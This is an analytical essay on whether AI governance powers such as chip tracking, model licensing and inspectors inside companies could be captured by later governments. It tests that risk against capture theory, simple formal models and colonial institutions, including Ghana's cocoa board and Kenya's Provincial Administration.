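# How institutions built for one controller get captured by the next: AI controls and the record of colonial administrations

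## The argument and its terms

When the Taliban took Kabul in August 2021, they gained control of databases and equipment that Western governments had left behind, including handheld scanners. American troops had used these to record the irises, fingerprints and faces of people who might pose a security risk and of Afghans who worked on American projects. In Human Rights Watch's *New Evidence that Biometric Data Systems Imperil Afghans* (March 2022), a former military commander said that Taliban forces held him for twelve days, took his fingerprints and scanned his irises with the same type of device. They told him they were checking whether he had been in the military and would kill him if he had. The scanner found no match, and they eventually let him go.

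It is unclear how much of the rest the Taliban could use. The Afghan government set up one database, the Afghan Automated Biometric Identification System, in 2009 to keep criminal suspects and Taliban members out of the army and police. The same records would let the Taliban identify soldiers and police officers, but Human Rights Watch could not establish whether the Taliban had access to them. A payroll system had incorporated the same biometric data. According to a former government adviser, ministry staff lost access to that system a week before Kabul fell and believed the United States had taken the servers out of the country.

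Governments are acquiring or debating powers to locate AI chips abroad, approve AI models before release, and place inspectors inside the companies that make them. Whoever governs next will inherit these powers along with the rest of the state. How likely is a later government to use them for its own ends, and can anything in their design prevent it? There is little direct evidence because the powers are so new, but colonial administrations left far more evidence of what happens to inherited powers. Within a few decades, dozens of newly independent governments took over police forces, licensing offices and emergency laws from rulers whose purposes they had opposed.

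### Capture by a successor and its neighbours

A control structure is an institution, law or device that lets its holder watch, permit or block what others do. Examples include the Afghan scanner and an office that issues licences. The controller is whoever can direct the structure at a given time, whether a government, a party, a company or a group of states. Inheritance occurs when a working control structure passes from one controller to the next. Repurposing occurs when a controller uses the structure for something its founders did not set it up to do.

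Capture by a successor occurs when a new controller inherits an institution and repurposes it for the controller's own advantage. A government that inherited a wartime rationing office and used it to distribute vaccines would have repurposed it, but few people would call that capture, because the government would not be doing it for its own advantage.

"Capture" already has an established meaning in the study of regulation. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define regulatory capture as a process in which an industry, by its own intent and action, repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. This can happen without anyone new taking over the regulator. Their oldest illustration is an 1892 letter from Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon afterwards became US attorney general. He was writing to a railroad president who was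 considering a campaign against the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated the railroads. Olney advised him "not to destroy the Commission, but to utilize it". A new government considering its predecessor's institutions might well reason the same way. But the letter is weaker evidence than its fame suggests because, as Carpenter and Moss point out, it records one interested lawyer's prediction, not what the Commission went on to do.

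They therefore require anyone who alleges capture to give an account of the public interest that evidence could refute, show that policy shifted away from it, and prove that the industry deliberately caused an appreciable part of the shift. A similar standard suits capture by a successor. The accuser should document the original purpose, show that the use changed after the handover, and show that the new controller directed the change and stood to gain by it. The commander's testimony meets this standard for one scanner, but it is only one man's word. For most of the Afghan databases, no one has yet proved that the new controller even inherited them.

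The term state capture comes from the study of corruption. In 2000 Hellman, Jones and Kaufmann, in *Seize the state, seize the day*, used it for firms in post-communist countries that shaped laws and rules through private payments to politicians and officials. They distinguished it from influence, in which firms shape the rules without paying, and from petty bribery over how officials apply the rules. The term has since come to overlap with capture by a successor, because many scholars now count people inside the state among the captors, as Kaufmann notes in R4D's *State Capture Matters*. In this wider usage, a president who bends inherited institutions to his own benefit also engages in state capture. But state capture can happen without a handover, and this report examines the effects of the handover.

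Function creep is the gradual widening of a system's use, typically under the same controller. Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, defines it as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change" in what a data-processing system properly does. An essay from the AI Now Institute treats function creep as normal for algorithmic systems, since the capacity to take on new functions is one of their core features. If that is right, reuse is harder to prevent, but a change of controller also matters less, because the system's use would have widened anyway.

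### Compute governance, licensing and monitoring

Compute is the computing power, mostly from specialised chips in data centres, that developers use to train and run AI models. Compute governance means steering AI by tracking, allocating or restricting compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, by Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, explains why chips are a convenient means of control. Training an advanced system takes tens of thousands of chips, which are hard to hide; governments can withhold physical objects more easily than algorithms; chips and their use can be measured; and very few companies can make them. The current American proposal, the Chip Security Act, aims to stop the smuggling of advanced chips to China. A House committee passed a version in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) reads that version as giving the Commerce Department up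 to a year to require a security mechanism of its choice on exported chips. The options include inspections of the buyer's site, company attestations and "pings", signals from the chip that confirm its location. The American semiconductor industry's association called the mandates potentially infeasible, but a congressman said that representatives of Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, told him they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Congress is negotiating the act as part of its annual defence bill. On 3 December the chair of the Senate Banking Committee signalled his support for a set of chip measures in that bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

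Licensing requires an authority's permission before an activity can take place. For example, a company may not sell a new drug until a regulator has approved it. The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced around the start of December 2026, would apply the same rule to the release of advanced AI models, and independent organisations would do the testing. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe this as in effect formalising what the Trump administration already does. A rival draft, the SAFE AI Act, would set federal safety standards and let the Commerce Secretary block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. A phrase like "unacceptably dangerous" leaves room for discretion, the freedom to decide case by case without a binding published rule.

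Monitoring is an authority's regular collection of information about AI developers, chips, models or users. It is the most advanced of these controls in American law. California, New York and Illinois have all enacted rules on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares. The SAFE draft would go further by putting government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them, even internally.

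Under the SAFE draft's timetable, a new administration could inherit the draft's powers soon after most of them take effect. The Commerce Secretary would gain emergency powers to halt a model almost at once, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. If Congress passed the draft in spring 2027, those measures would take effect in autumn 2028, and the next president takes office in January 2029. Congress would therefore vote without knowing which administration would be the first to hold the full set of powers for more than a few months.

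### The argument in four premises

The worry about AI controls can be put as an argument:

1. A control structure works for whoever holds it.
2. New controllers usually keep the control structures they inherit.
3. Compute governance, licensing and monitoring are control structures of this kind.
4. Safeguards do not reliably prevent reuse.

Therefore a later controller is likely to capture AI controls.

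The conclusion does not yet follow from the premises, which give the successor the means and the opportunity but no motive. The usual way to supply one is to borrow from the theory of regulatory capture. *Democracy and Industry Capture of the Executive* traces that theory to the economist George Stigler, who wrote in 1971 that the power of the state is a "potential resource or threat to every industry". If the same is true for political factions, a new government has reason to use the structure against its rivals and to fear what they would do with it. This is plausible, though many governments have left such tools alone.

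"Likely" also needs care. If each of the four premises has an 80 percent chance of holding in a particular succession, given that the earlier ones hold, the chance that all four hold is only 41 percent, before any allowance for motive. But the conclusion concerns any later controller, so the risk accumulates. A 20 percent chance of capture at each change of controller comes to about 59 percent over four changes, if the changes are independent. They probably aren't, since a safeguard that holds once may well hold again, but a modest risk at each election can still add up to a large one over the life of an institution.

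### Hard cases for the definitions

An elected successor may change a regulator's purpose openly and by law. Suppose a new majority amends a model-licensing statute so that the licensing office also checks whether models are safe for children. This is inheritance and repurposing, but it may not be capture. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests that the public interest can be read from the statutes that Congress has passed, the president has signed and the courts have upheld against any challenge. By that standard, an open, lawful change is not capture. The standard works well while courts and elections are independent of the successor, but it fails once a ruling party can pass any statute it likes and appoint the judges who review it. An amendment that denied licences to models whose answers embarrassed the governing party would be capture, however large the majority that passed it. Legality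 is therefore useful but inconclusive evidence of whose advantage a change serves.

When the same ruler uses an old power for a new purpose, this is repurposing, and often function creep, but not capture by a successor, because control has not changed hands. Such cases are still relevant to the argument because they show how easily a structure can be put to another use and whether its safeguards held, but they are not evidence of what new rulers do with the structures they inherit. The controller changes when a new president takes office, even if the same party stays in power, because a different person now directs the structure. A reshuffle of ministers under the same president does not change the controller.

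A successor may also abolish an institution and rebuild it under another name. If the new body received most of the old one's staff, files, equipment and legal powers, it inherited the old structure. If the successor copied only the idea, it built a new one. The Taliban in 2023 were a borderline case. According to Privacy International's *Taliban plan large-scale camera network in Afghan cities*, they might revive a surveillance plan that the Americans had devised before leaving. Carrying out that plan would not count as inheritance, because it was never a working structure, but taking over cameras that the previous government had left running would. The distinction affects any count of how often new rulers keep the institutions they receive. Going by names alone misses institutions that survived under new ones, and treating every resemblance as survival makes it impossible for the second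 premise to be false.

### What would count against each premise

If control structures often stopped working when they changed hands, the claim that they work for whoever holds them would be wrong. Many depend on people who can refuse to cooperate. A person familiar with one of the Afghan systems told Human Rights Watch that the Taliban had detained two senior employees of the company that maintained it, in order to force the company to keep supporting the system, and that the company refused. Records can also be inaccurate before a successor takes over. Five Afghan judges had concealed their profession when they registered for the national identity card, and a deputy commander had registered as a farmer, because they feared the Taliban might one day read the entries. This made the database less reliable for the controller that built it as well.

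The argument's premise is that new controllers usually keep the institutions they inherit. Famous survivals, such as the colonial marketing boards that bought farmers' export crops, cannot show how often this happens, because institutions that a new ruler closed in the first year leave fewer records. Testing the premise requires a list of every institution the new rulers inherited, including those they shut down. The premise is wrong if they closed most of them, or kept them only until they could afford replacements.

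AI controls might be of little use to whoever captures them. Heim and colleagues note that technical progress keeps reducing the compute needed for any given ability, so chip controls become somewhat less effective over time. A control that has weakened before it changes hands offers a successor little. Narrow controls would also be less useful to a successor. A check that reveals only whether a chip has left its approved destination is less useful to a hostile government than a log of what the chip computes. Yet the same researchers, who regard compute as a promising place to govern AI, warn that control over it could infringe civil liberties and entrench authoritarian regimes.

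Evidence that safeguards work has to come from successors who tried to redirect a structure and failed because of some identifiable feature of it. The Afghan payroll servers may be an example, if the Americans did remove them, but that protection would have come from a departing power in its last week. Heim and colleagues recommend safeguards that a legislature can write in from the start, including limits on what information regulators may demand, court review, and inspectors general inside the regulator. All of these rely on judges or officials whom a determined successor might replace. Heim and colleagues also discuss a more speculative arrangement, in which several parties would share cryptographic control over whether a risky training run could begin. A new government that replaced all its own officials would still need the other parties' consent.

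## Why new rulers keep the institutions they take over

The German sociologist Max Weber argued that a bureaucracy is "easily made to work for anybody who knows how to gain control over it". The argument appears in an essay published after his death in 1920 and reprinted in *The Anthropology of the State*. Modern officials are loyal to an office and its rules, whereas a feudal lord's followers were loyal to him personally and might refuse to serve whoever displaced him. An occupying army, Weber thought, therefore needs to replace only the top officials. His peacetime example was Bismarck, who spent years removing independent statesmen from the German government. When Bismarck resigned, he was surprised to see his former ministers carry on as if nothing much had happened.

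Weber's reasons for this also explain why a new ruler would keep the apparatus. Officials depend on their posts for a living, and the public depends on their work. Nobody outside has the training to replace them at short notice, so chaos follows if the work stops. Weber thought anarchists who hoped to end domination by burning the state's files were naive, because the habit of obeying rules would survive without the files. Abolishing the institution therefore causes immediate disruption, whereas a new ruler can keep it without deciding anything.

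But the same essay describes conditions under which officials stop serving whoever is at the top. If tax revenue is too unsteady to pay their regular salaries, they start collecting taxes for themselves and treat the office as their own property. Elected officials don't owe their standing to their superiors. Committees are slower than single officials and more independent of the people above them. And any political master is a "dilettante" facing experts who keep their knowledge secret. A new ruler may therefore get less out of an inherited institution than its formal powers suggest. A founder can also build in elections and committees to make an institution harder for a successor to direct.

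### What survived the French Revolution

Tocqueville argued in *The State of Society in France Before the Revolution of 1789* that the monarchy had built the centralised administration commonly credited to the Revolution. Well before 1789, a royal council in Paris, a finance minister and about thirty provincial agents called intendants ran most taxes, roads, policing and poor relief. He argued that the French put up with conscription during the Revolution partly because the intendants had long made young men draw lots for the militia. Many of the monarchy's institutions passed into modern France under new names, though the state corps of road and bridge engineers kept its original name.

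Tocqueville gives weaker support to the second premise, that new controllers usually keep what they inherit, since he called centralisation "the only portion of the political constitution of the monarchy which survived the Revolution". He thought it survived because it was the only part that could adapt to the new society.

His description also suggests, though he does not say so, that officials whom one government can dismiss are useful to the next, which gives it a further reason to keep them. The government could dismiss an intendant at any time, but many older officers had bought their posts, which nobody could take away. The crown had already learned to bypass these officers. Officials who had once assessed the main direct tax still existed in the eighteenth century, but the intendants had taken over nearly all of their work. A new government may likewise leave officials it cannot dismiss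 in their posts and give their work to someone else.

In 1911 Robert Michels suggested why a movement that had fought the old state would want its tools, which neither Weber nor Tocqueville explains. His "iron law of oligarchy", based mainly on the German Social Democrats, holds that any large organisation needs permanent leaders, who acquire skills, information and control of funds that ordinary members lack, and use these advantages to stay in charge. A party founded to overthrow a hierarchy therefore already has its own when it takes office. Weber also observed that professional party officials and union secretaries ran the mass democratic parties. "Law" is too strong for a generalisation that rests so heavily on one kind of party. Still, if Michels was even roughly right, a movement's opposition to the old rulers is a poor guide to what it will do with their institutions.

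### Marx's case for breaking the machine

Karl Marx agreed with Tocqueville about past revolutions. He wrote of the French state that "all revolutions perfected this machine instead of breaking it", and that the competing parties treated possession of it as the main prize of victory (*The Eighteenth Brumaire of Louis Bonaparte*, in a passage republished as *The Centralization of Power*, 2016).

Karl Marx expected a workers' revolution to be different from earlier revolutions. After the Paris Commune, the revolutionary council that governed the city for about ten weeks in 1871, he concluded in *The Civil War in France* that workers who win power cannot just take over the "ready-made state machinery" and use it for their own ends. He and Friedrich Engels repeated the sentence in their 1872 preface to the *Communist Manifesto*. According to Lenin, this was the only correction to the *Manifesto*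 that Marx thought necessary.

In his 1891 introduction to *The Civil War in France*, Engels took the sentence to mean that the workers had to do away with the machinery of repression so as not to lose the supremacy they had only just won. He wrote that they also had to be able to recall every deputy and official at any moment, as protection against their own side. This reasoning accepts the first premise, because the workers had reason to destroy the machinery only if they expected it to work for their enemies. The sentence could also mean that the old state would not work for its new owners, which would contradict that premise.

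The World Socialist Movement's *Karl Marx and the Paris Commune* offers a third reading, based on Marx's drafts, in which the workers first take over the old bureaucracy and then break it up. If this reading is right, even a revolution that follows Marx's plan first puts the new rulers in charge of the old bureaucracy, and the result depends on whether they then break it up.

The Commune is limited evidence here. Solidarity recounts that the Commune's first decree abolished the standing army. But the regular army had already withdrawn to Versailles with the national government, so the Commune did not control the force it was abolishing. That army retook Paris in May.

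### Elites that outlast a change of constitution

Economists and political scientists have since tried to define these incentives precisely. In *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2008) ask why a large political change, such as the end of colonial rule in Latin America, can leave economic life much as it was. They distinguish de jure power, which a constitution allocates, from de facto power, which a group gets from wealth, weapons or organisation.

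In their model, a small elite and a large body of citizens compete for control in every period. Each member of the elite decides how much to spend on the group's de facto power, for example on bribery or paramilitaries. The citizens' strength varies by chance, since they sometimes organise well and sometimes badly, and democracy adds a fixed amount to it. The winner chooses whether the labour market is competitive or holds wages down, and also chooses the next period's political regime. Because few people share the elite's gains, each member has much more at stake than any one citizen, and in equilibrium only the elite spends on de facto power.

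A member of the elite keeps spending until the last unit of money buys one unit of expected gain. If money buys as much power in a democracy as outside one, the arrival of democracy changes neither the price nor the prize, so the elite spends just enough extra to restore its old odds:

θ_D = θ_N + η / (φM)

Here θ_D and θ_N are each elite member's spending with and without democracy, η is the extra power democracy gives the citizens, φ is the power that one unit of spending buys, and M is the number of elite members. Suppose democracy gives the citizens 50 extra units of power, the elite has 100 members, and one unit of spending buys one unit of power. Each member then spends half a unit more than they would without democracy, and the elite wins exactly as often.

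Acemoglu and Robinson call this result invariance. It fails if money buys less power in a democracy, or if each further unit of power costs more than the last, because the elite then offsets only part of the change. Their model also implies, surprisingly, that a larger democratic advantage for the citizens makes elite control more likely, so long as spending still pays. The elite has more to fear from democracy, so it spends more to avoid it. Democracy can become permanent only when the advantage is large enough to make spending pointless. A reform is more likely to last if it also limits the elite's means of influence or reduces what the elite could gain from control.

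The paper supports the second premise less than its title suggests. Its leading example is the American South, where slavery ended and former slaves gained the vote, but landowners kept labour cheap by restricting workers' movement, taking the vote away again, and using violence. The outcome persisted even though the specific institution, slavery, did not. In a companion lecture, *The Persistence and Change of Institutions in the Americas*, Acemoglu and Robinson stress that specific institutions vary a great deal over periods as long as a century. The landowners were also the old controller, which had survived a formal change of regime. It is worth checking whether the people who direct an institution have changed before calling it inherited.

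Persistence can also end up being true by definition. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024), in its background paper for the economics prize that Acemoglu and Robinson shared, calls institutions "almost by definition persistent". If only lasting arrangements count as institutions, any list of institutions will show that they last.

### Building what a rival may inherit

*The Origins of State Capacity* (Besley and Persson 2009) models the earlier decision to build state capacity, meaning the ability to enforce contracts and collect taxes. The model has two periods and two groups. In the first period, the group in office can pay to expand the state's capacity. Chance then determines who governs in the second period and how badly the country needs something of common benefit, such as defence against an invader. If the need is great enough, whoever governs taxes both groups to pay for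 it. Otherwise the ruling group, which may not be the one that built the capacity, taxes the other as heavily as that capacity allows and keeps the proceeds.

In simplified notation, the value that the first government places on one more unit of future revenue is

v = (1 − h)a + h(s − w)d

where h is the chance that no common need arises, a is the average value of public spending when one does, s is the government's chance of staying in office, w is its group's share of the wealth behind the country's most productive projects, and d is how much more weight a ruling group gives to its own members than to the others. The second term is negative when s is smaller than w, because the group then expects to lose more as a taxpayer than it gains as a ruler.

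In a hypothetical example, a group has half the wealth and a 40 percent chance of staying in office, and d is 1. If no common need can ever arise, v is −0.1, and the group will not pay to build a better tax office. If there is a 10 percent chance of a need for which public spending would be worth 2, v is 0.2 − 0.09, or 0.11, and some investment becomes worthwhile even though a rival will probably inherit the result. A fairly small chance of a shared emergency can therefore outweigh the risk that a rival will take over.

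The model also implies that governments that feel secure build more, especially where rulers pay little attention to minorities. Besley and Persson illustrate this with Britain under the Whigs, who dominated Parliament from 1715 to 1759 while taxes rose from 16 to 20 percent of national income. This is weak support because it is a single case, with wars and much else going on at the time, and they say they know of no systematic evidence on the point. In their cross-country data, stronger states are associated with past wars and parliamentary government, but they don't claim that either was the cause.

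Their model assumes that new rulers keep the state capacity they inherit, so it cannot show that they do. In the model, capacity never wears out and no government may reduce it. This explains why a ruler might decline to build capacity that a rival could later use, but leaves out the rival's choice, after taking power, of whether to keep it.

### Insulating an agency before losing it

A government that expects to lose office can also try to design an institution that limits what its successor can do. The political scientist Terry Moe developed this idea in *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure* (1989). Whoever won most recently holds public authority, so today's winners know that their opponents may soon direct the agency they are creating. This gives them reason to write detailed rules into the law, give staff secure careers, or make the agency partly independent of the president. These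 features also restrict the winners, who accept this because they expect to be out of office for part of the agency's life.

Opponents also have a say in an agency's design, and they may not want it to work at all, so Moe describes each agency as "a unique structural reflection of its own politics". The conflict continues after the agency is founded. Opponents look for chances to impose structures that hamper it and open it to outside control, its supporters have to defend it, and presidents try to align it with their own priorities. Career staff join in too, with interests of their own.

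On Moe's account, insulation does not always protect the public. A rule that prevents abuse by a successor may also prevent an elected government from ending a bad policy. Another rule may look like a safeguard when its author only wanted the agency to fail. Either way, insulation has drawbacks, as Weber's remarks about slow committees imply, and a founder has to decide whether the protection is worth them.

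### A worked example

The following illustration, with invented numbers, puts building, inheriting and insulating together. A power is worth B to the party that holds it, costs a party L when a rival holds it, and costs c to build. The government's chance of losing office is q. Building pays if

(1 − q)B − qL − c > 0

Let B be 10, L be 20 and c be 4. The left-hand side is then 6 − 30q, so a government builds the power only if q, its chance of losing office, is below 0.20. For an heir, c drops out, which leaves 10 − 30q, so it keeps the power if q is below 0.33. A government with a 0.25 chance of losing office would therefore not create this power, but would keep it if a predecessor had created it.

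Now suppose the founder insulates the power with rules that bind every holder. The rules lower B to 8, because the founder loses some freedom too, and L to 5, because they prevent most of what a rival could do to hurt the founder. If the cost of building stays at 4, the limits rise to 0.31 for a founder and 0.62 for an heir, so insulation makes the power both safer to build and longer lasting.

With these numbers, a government would choose the uninsulated power if its chance of losing office is below 0.12, and the insulated one if its chance is between 0.12 and 0.31. Above 0.31, it would build neither. This is a simple version of Moe's argument. It implies that the governments most confident of staying in office have the least reason to add safeguards, so if they lose, their successors get the power without any.

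The example assumes that the heir gets the full value of 8 from the insulated power, but an heir who wanted the power mainly to hurt its opponents would get much less. Even then, the insulated power lasts longer than the plain one unless its value to the heir falls below 2.5. This isn't necessarily a reason to avoid insulation, because reducing L from 20 to 5 means that a rival does a quarter of the damage in each term. Total damage rises only if rivals hold the insulated power for more than four times as long as they would hold the plain one.

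The calculation changes if the power helps its holder stay in office, as a surveillance service that watches the opposition might. Suppose the uninsulated power cuts the chance of losing office by 0.10. The limits, stated as the chance of losing office without the power, become 0.30 for a founder and 0.43 for an heir. If staying in office is also worth 20 for other reasons, the extra 0.10 chance of keeping it adds 2 to the value of the power, and the limits rise to 0.37 and 0.50.

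| Version of the power | A founder builds if q is below | An heir keeps it if q is below |
|---|---|---|
| Uninsulated | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Insulated | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Uninsulated, and lowers q by 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| The same, with office itself worth 20 | 0.37 | 0.50 |

If insulation would remove this electoral advantage, the founder in the last row never chooses it, because the uninsulated version is worth more at every value of q that makes building worthwhile. Founders are then least willing to insulate the powers that most need safeguards against a successor.

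One partial check is that a power that entrenches its holder will also entrench a rival, which makes losing it worse. If L rises from 20 to 30 as a result, the limits in the last row fall back to 0.30 and 0.40. A founder who anticipates this will be more cautious, but one who is sure of winning has little reason to be.

### When new rulers dismantle

Some new rulers get rid of the institutions they inherit, which is the obvious objection to any theory of why rulers keep them. In the basic example, an heir dismantles an inherited power when q is greater than B/(B + L). This is more likely if the heir expects to lose office soon (high q), if the power would be terrible in a rival's hands (high L), or if it is of little use to the heir (low B).

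Engels's argument about the Commune fits the first two conditions. At a 90 percent chance of defeat, keeping the uninsulated power is worth −17. People who have suffered under an institution also know from experience how large L can be. The same logic applies to a government that is almost certain to lose office. If the Americans did take the Afghan payroll servers with them before Kabul fell, they acted as the model predicts.

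The basic example omits the disruption that abolition can cause. If that disruption is worth 2, as Weber's warning about chaos suggests it might be, the heir keeps the power up to a q of 0.40 rather than 0.33. Abolition also achieves less if a rival can simply rebuild. If a rival would do so half the time, the heir keeps the power up to a q of 0.50 without the disruption and 0.60 with it. Abolition therefore achieves more against physical systems and accumulated records than against powers that exist mainly on paper, because a legislature can pass a repealed law again in a week, while an archive that took twenty years to collect is much harder to replace.

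Timing also favours keeping an institution, because new rulers usually decide what to do with it soon after a victory, when their rivals are weakest and defeat seems remote. An independence movement that has just won nearly every seat may reasonably put q close to zero. A fragile coalition, whose members each fear that another will end up controlling the police, has much more reason to dismantle or insulate the institution. On this account, the second premise holds for secure successors but often fails for insecure ones, so whether "usually" is right depends on how secure new rulers tend to be.

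The model leaves out conviction. Some rulers abolish a power because they think it wrong, whatever their prospects at the next election. Counting this as a low B would make the model fit every case after the fact, because we would be inferring how much rulers valued the power from whether they kept it. A fair test needs facts recorded before the decision, such as the size of the new government's majority and whether its leaders had been imprisoned under the law they inherited.

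## What independent governments kept from colonial rule

Kwame Nkrumah, Jomo Kenyatta, Jawaharlal Nehru and Robert Mugabe all spent time in prison or detention under the governments they replaced, so Ghana, Kenya, India and Zimbabwe are good places to check whether suffering under an institution makes a ruler likely to abolish it. On the whole, these men kept the institutions they inherited. In *The Barrel of a Gun* (1970), the South African journalist Ruth First wrote that Africa's new rulers "had criticized not so much the system as its incumbents". But the four men also came to power with clear majorities, and a ruler who doesn't expect to lose office has little reason to fear what a rival would do with the police.

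There were exceptions, some dramatic. The famous cases of colonial institutions surviving independence do not establish how often new rulers keep what they inherit, but they show what a new ruler receives and how soon it uses the institution against its own opponents.

### Crop marketing boards

Britain created the West African marketing boards during the Second World War. When the war closed part of the world market, the British government agreed to buy the whole cocoa crop of the Gold Coast (colonial Ghana) to stop the farmers' price from collapsing. Official boards then gained a legal monopoly over most of the region's export crops, and Britain kept the system after the war. The stated aim was to steady the price by paying farmers less than the world price in good years, saving the difference, and paying them more in bad years. According to *African Agriculture Misunderstood* (Levi, 1974),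 supporters also hoped that the boards would weaken the big trading companies and cut out unnecessary middlemen.

The Gold Coast board was the sole buyer of cocoa and set its own price, so it could tax farmers without calling it a tax. In its first season, 1947–48, it paid them about £75 a ton for cocoa that sold for about £200. Nkrumah's party won the 1951 election and shared power with the British governor until independence in 1957, which gave it influence over the board during those six years. In 1954 his government froze the price at 72 shillings for a 60-pound load, about £134 a ton, when cocoa was selling for more than £350. Both times, farmers received less than two-fifths of the sale price.

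The board's beneficiaries changed. A subsidiary of the board lent money to farmers, and in 1956 a commission of inquiry found that it had favoured supporters of Nkrumah's party. The political scientist Robert Bates based much of *Markets and States in Tropical Africa* (1981) on cases like this one, arguing that African governments took a growing share of the crop's value to pay for patronage and that Ghana's farmers responded by switching from cocoa to food crops. The army and police overthrew Nkrumah in February 1966, soon after another price cut, but the new government kept the board. Cocoa production then declined for nearly two decades.

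The board survived that as well and never lost its monopoly on exports. Later reforms raised the farmers' share, and production more than doubled. By the 2000s, according to *An African Success Story*, Ghana's farmers were receiving a relatively large share of export earnings. The same institution impoverished farmers under some governments and served them fairly well under others. This supports the premise that a control structure works for whoever holds it, but also means that a bad period under one controller need not be permanent.

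Levi's yearly figures for palm kernels, then Sierra Leone's main export crop, allow a closer comparison. Sierra Leone's board paid an average of 60 percent of the export price in 1950–60, the last full years of British rule, and 61 percent in 1962–72, the first full years of independence. On these figures, independence made almost no difference to the share that farmers received. Part of the remainder covered transport and handling, so not all of it was tax. The farmers' share was lowest when world prices were unusually high, at 48 percent in 1951, under the British, and 47 percent in 1968.

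The squeeze on farmers came later, under Siaka Stevens, who governed from 1968 to 1985. LitCharts' *Why Nations Fail*, a study guide to the 2012 book by Acemoglu and Robinson, reports that Stevens paid farmers as little as a tenth of their harvest's value. The book's other figures are less extreme. Between the mid-1960s and the end of Stevens's rule, the farmers' share of the world price fell from 56 to 37 percent for palm kernels and from 48 to 19 percent for cocoa. Levi's numbers for 1969–71 are between 55 and 59 percent, so for palm kernels at least, the lowest shares must have come after his series ends. A successor may therefore run an institution much as its founder did for a decade before anyone uses it fully.

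The board also changed how it spent its money. Until the mid-1960s it gave much of its surplus to the government for "development purposes" and invested most of the rest in British government securities, so some of the poorest farmers in the world were lending to the British Treasury. From 1964 it spent over ten million leones on its own projects, including an instant-coffee factory that it bought but never built and a palm-kernel mill that opened in 1967 and closed the next year. By the end of 1966 it could not pay for the crops on offer and had to borrow. It cleared the debt in 1968 by keeping the gain from a jump in world prices.

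The economist Gerald Helleiner defended the boards as efficient tax collectors whose surpluses paid for roads, research and universities that farmers would never have funded on their own. Levi replied that the tax shrank the crop. He estimated that a 10 percent cut in the real price reduced the supply of palm kernels by about 8 percent, and that in many years farmers lost more than twice as much income as the authorities gained. The income estimate leaves out the value of the time farmers saved by cracking fewer nuts. When Levi included it, farmers' losses exceeded the revenue by 5 to 37 percent, depending on the year. Farmers could respond to a low price by producing less, which limited how much any controller could extract.

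### Kenya's Provincial Administration

Kenya's Provincial Administration, which Britain set up in 1900, was a chain of appointed officials running from the governor, through provincial and district commissioners, to local chiefs. Branch and Cheeseman (2006), in *The Politics of Control in Kenya*, describe how it grew, especially during the war of the 1950s against Mau Mau, an uprising centred on the Kikuyu of Central Province. The number of administrative officers doubled from 184 in 1951 to 370 in 1962. They collected taxes, ran African courts, regulated elections and had their own police force, the tribal police. They also stopped African political organisations from raising funds and refused them permission for public meetings.

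Africans took over the posts quickly and held all of them by early 1965. Many of the recruits from Central Province were loyalists, Kikuyu who had sided with the government against Mau Mau. As independence approached, some departing British officials suggested turning the administration into a more accountable form of local government. The new African officials disagreed. John Michuki, who had just become district commissioner in Nyeri, praised the tribal police for its "unofficial, liberal outlook" and opposed abolishing it.

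Kenya's independence constitution of 1963 divided power between the centre and elected regional assemblies, and gave an independent commission the job of appointing public servants. Oginga Odinga, the home affairs minister, kept the tribal police and the appointment of chiefs under central control, contrary to the constitution. A year later the government abolished the regions and put the commissioners under the president's office. Kenya's new rulers had therefore kept the administration but removed the limits on it within a year of independence, when those limits had barely begun to work.

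In 1966 Odinga broke with Kenyatta and helped to found the Kenya People's Union, which wanted to redistribute land to the poor. He now faced the apparatus he had saved, because the law still required a district commissioner's licence for every political meeting, even those organised by MPs. That February an MP named J. M. Shikuku had reminded parliament that the "imperialist Government" introduced these licences "because they were afraid of us", and asked whether an African majority government was afraid too. In the by-elections that followed the split, the new party's candidates complained that officials refused them permits for rallies. MPs alleged that officials also threatened the party's voters with detention, eviction from land settlement schemes and the loss of government loans. These accusations come from the losing side, but there is stronger evidence from 1968, when the administration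 got every one of the party's candidates disqualified on technicalities.

In 1963 Odinga was a senior minister in a party that had just won a national election, and he had little reason to expect that the powers kept from colonial rule would soon be used against him. His case fits the idea that rulers decide what to keep when defeat seems unlikely. It also shows that a ruler can lose control of an institution while his party remains in office.

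The British had used meeting licences to hold back a popular movement that threatened them, and Kenyatta's officials used the same law for the same purpose, with a different target and beneficiary. By a strict definition, the Kenyan case is inheritance without repurposing. It is strong evidence that new rulers keep the institutions they are given. Because the licensing law was harmful from the start, the case is weaker evidence that new rulers turn harmless institutions into harmful ones.

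The new controller may also have been less new than it appeared. Branch and Cheeseman argue that the British had spent a decade choosing their successors. In 1957 a loyalty test in the areas affected by Mau Mau left only 7.4 percent of adults in Central Province registered to vote, and loyalists benefited from elections, land reform and government jobs. First likewise wrote of "largely hand-picked heirs". If much of the old coalition stayed in charge, it's less surprising that it kept its instruments. But Kenyatta was hardly a British choice, since the British had locked him up for most of the 1950s as the supposed leader of Mau Mau.

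The administration outlasted Kenyatta. His successor, Daniel arap Moi, used it to help win the multi-party elections of 1992 and 1997, and the coalition that defeated Moi's party in 2002 also kept it. Major change came only with the 2010 constitution and the elections of March 2013, which brought in elected county governments. Cheeseman, Lynch and Willis, in *Decentralisation in Kenya*, call this the country's biggest political transformation since independence. But the national government still appoints a commissioner to every county.

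### Rule through chiefs

In much of Africa, Britain governed villages through chiefs, a method known as indirect rule. Mahmood Mamdani, a Ugandan scholar, argued in *Citizen and Subject* (1996) that this made the chiefs despots. Britain gave them the power to tax, judge and punish, and they answered to Britain rather than to the people they ruled. Mamdani thought this despotism survived independence and helped destroy democracy. Some new governments kept the chiefs and others attacked them, but he thought this made little difference to whether democracy survived. Scholars dispute how much of later authoritarianism colonial rule can explain.

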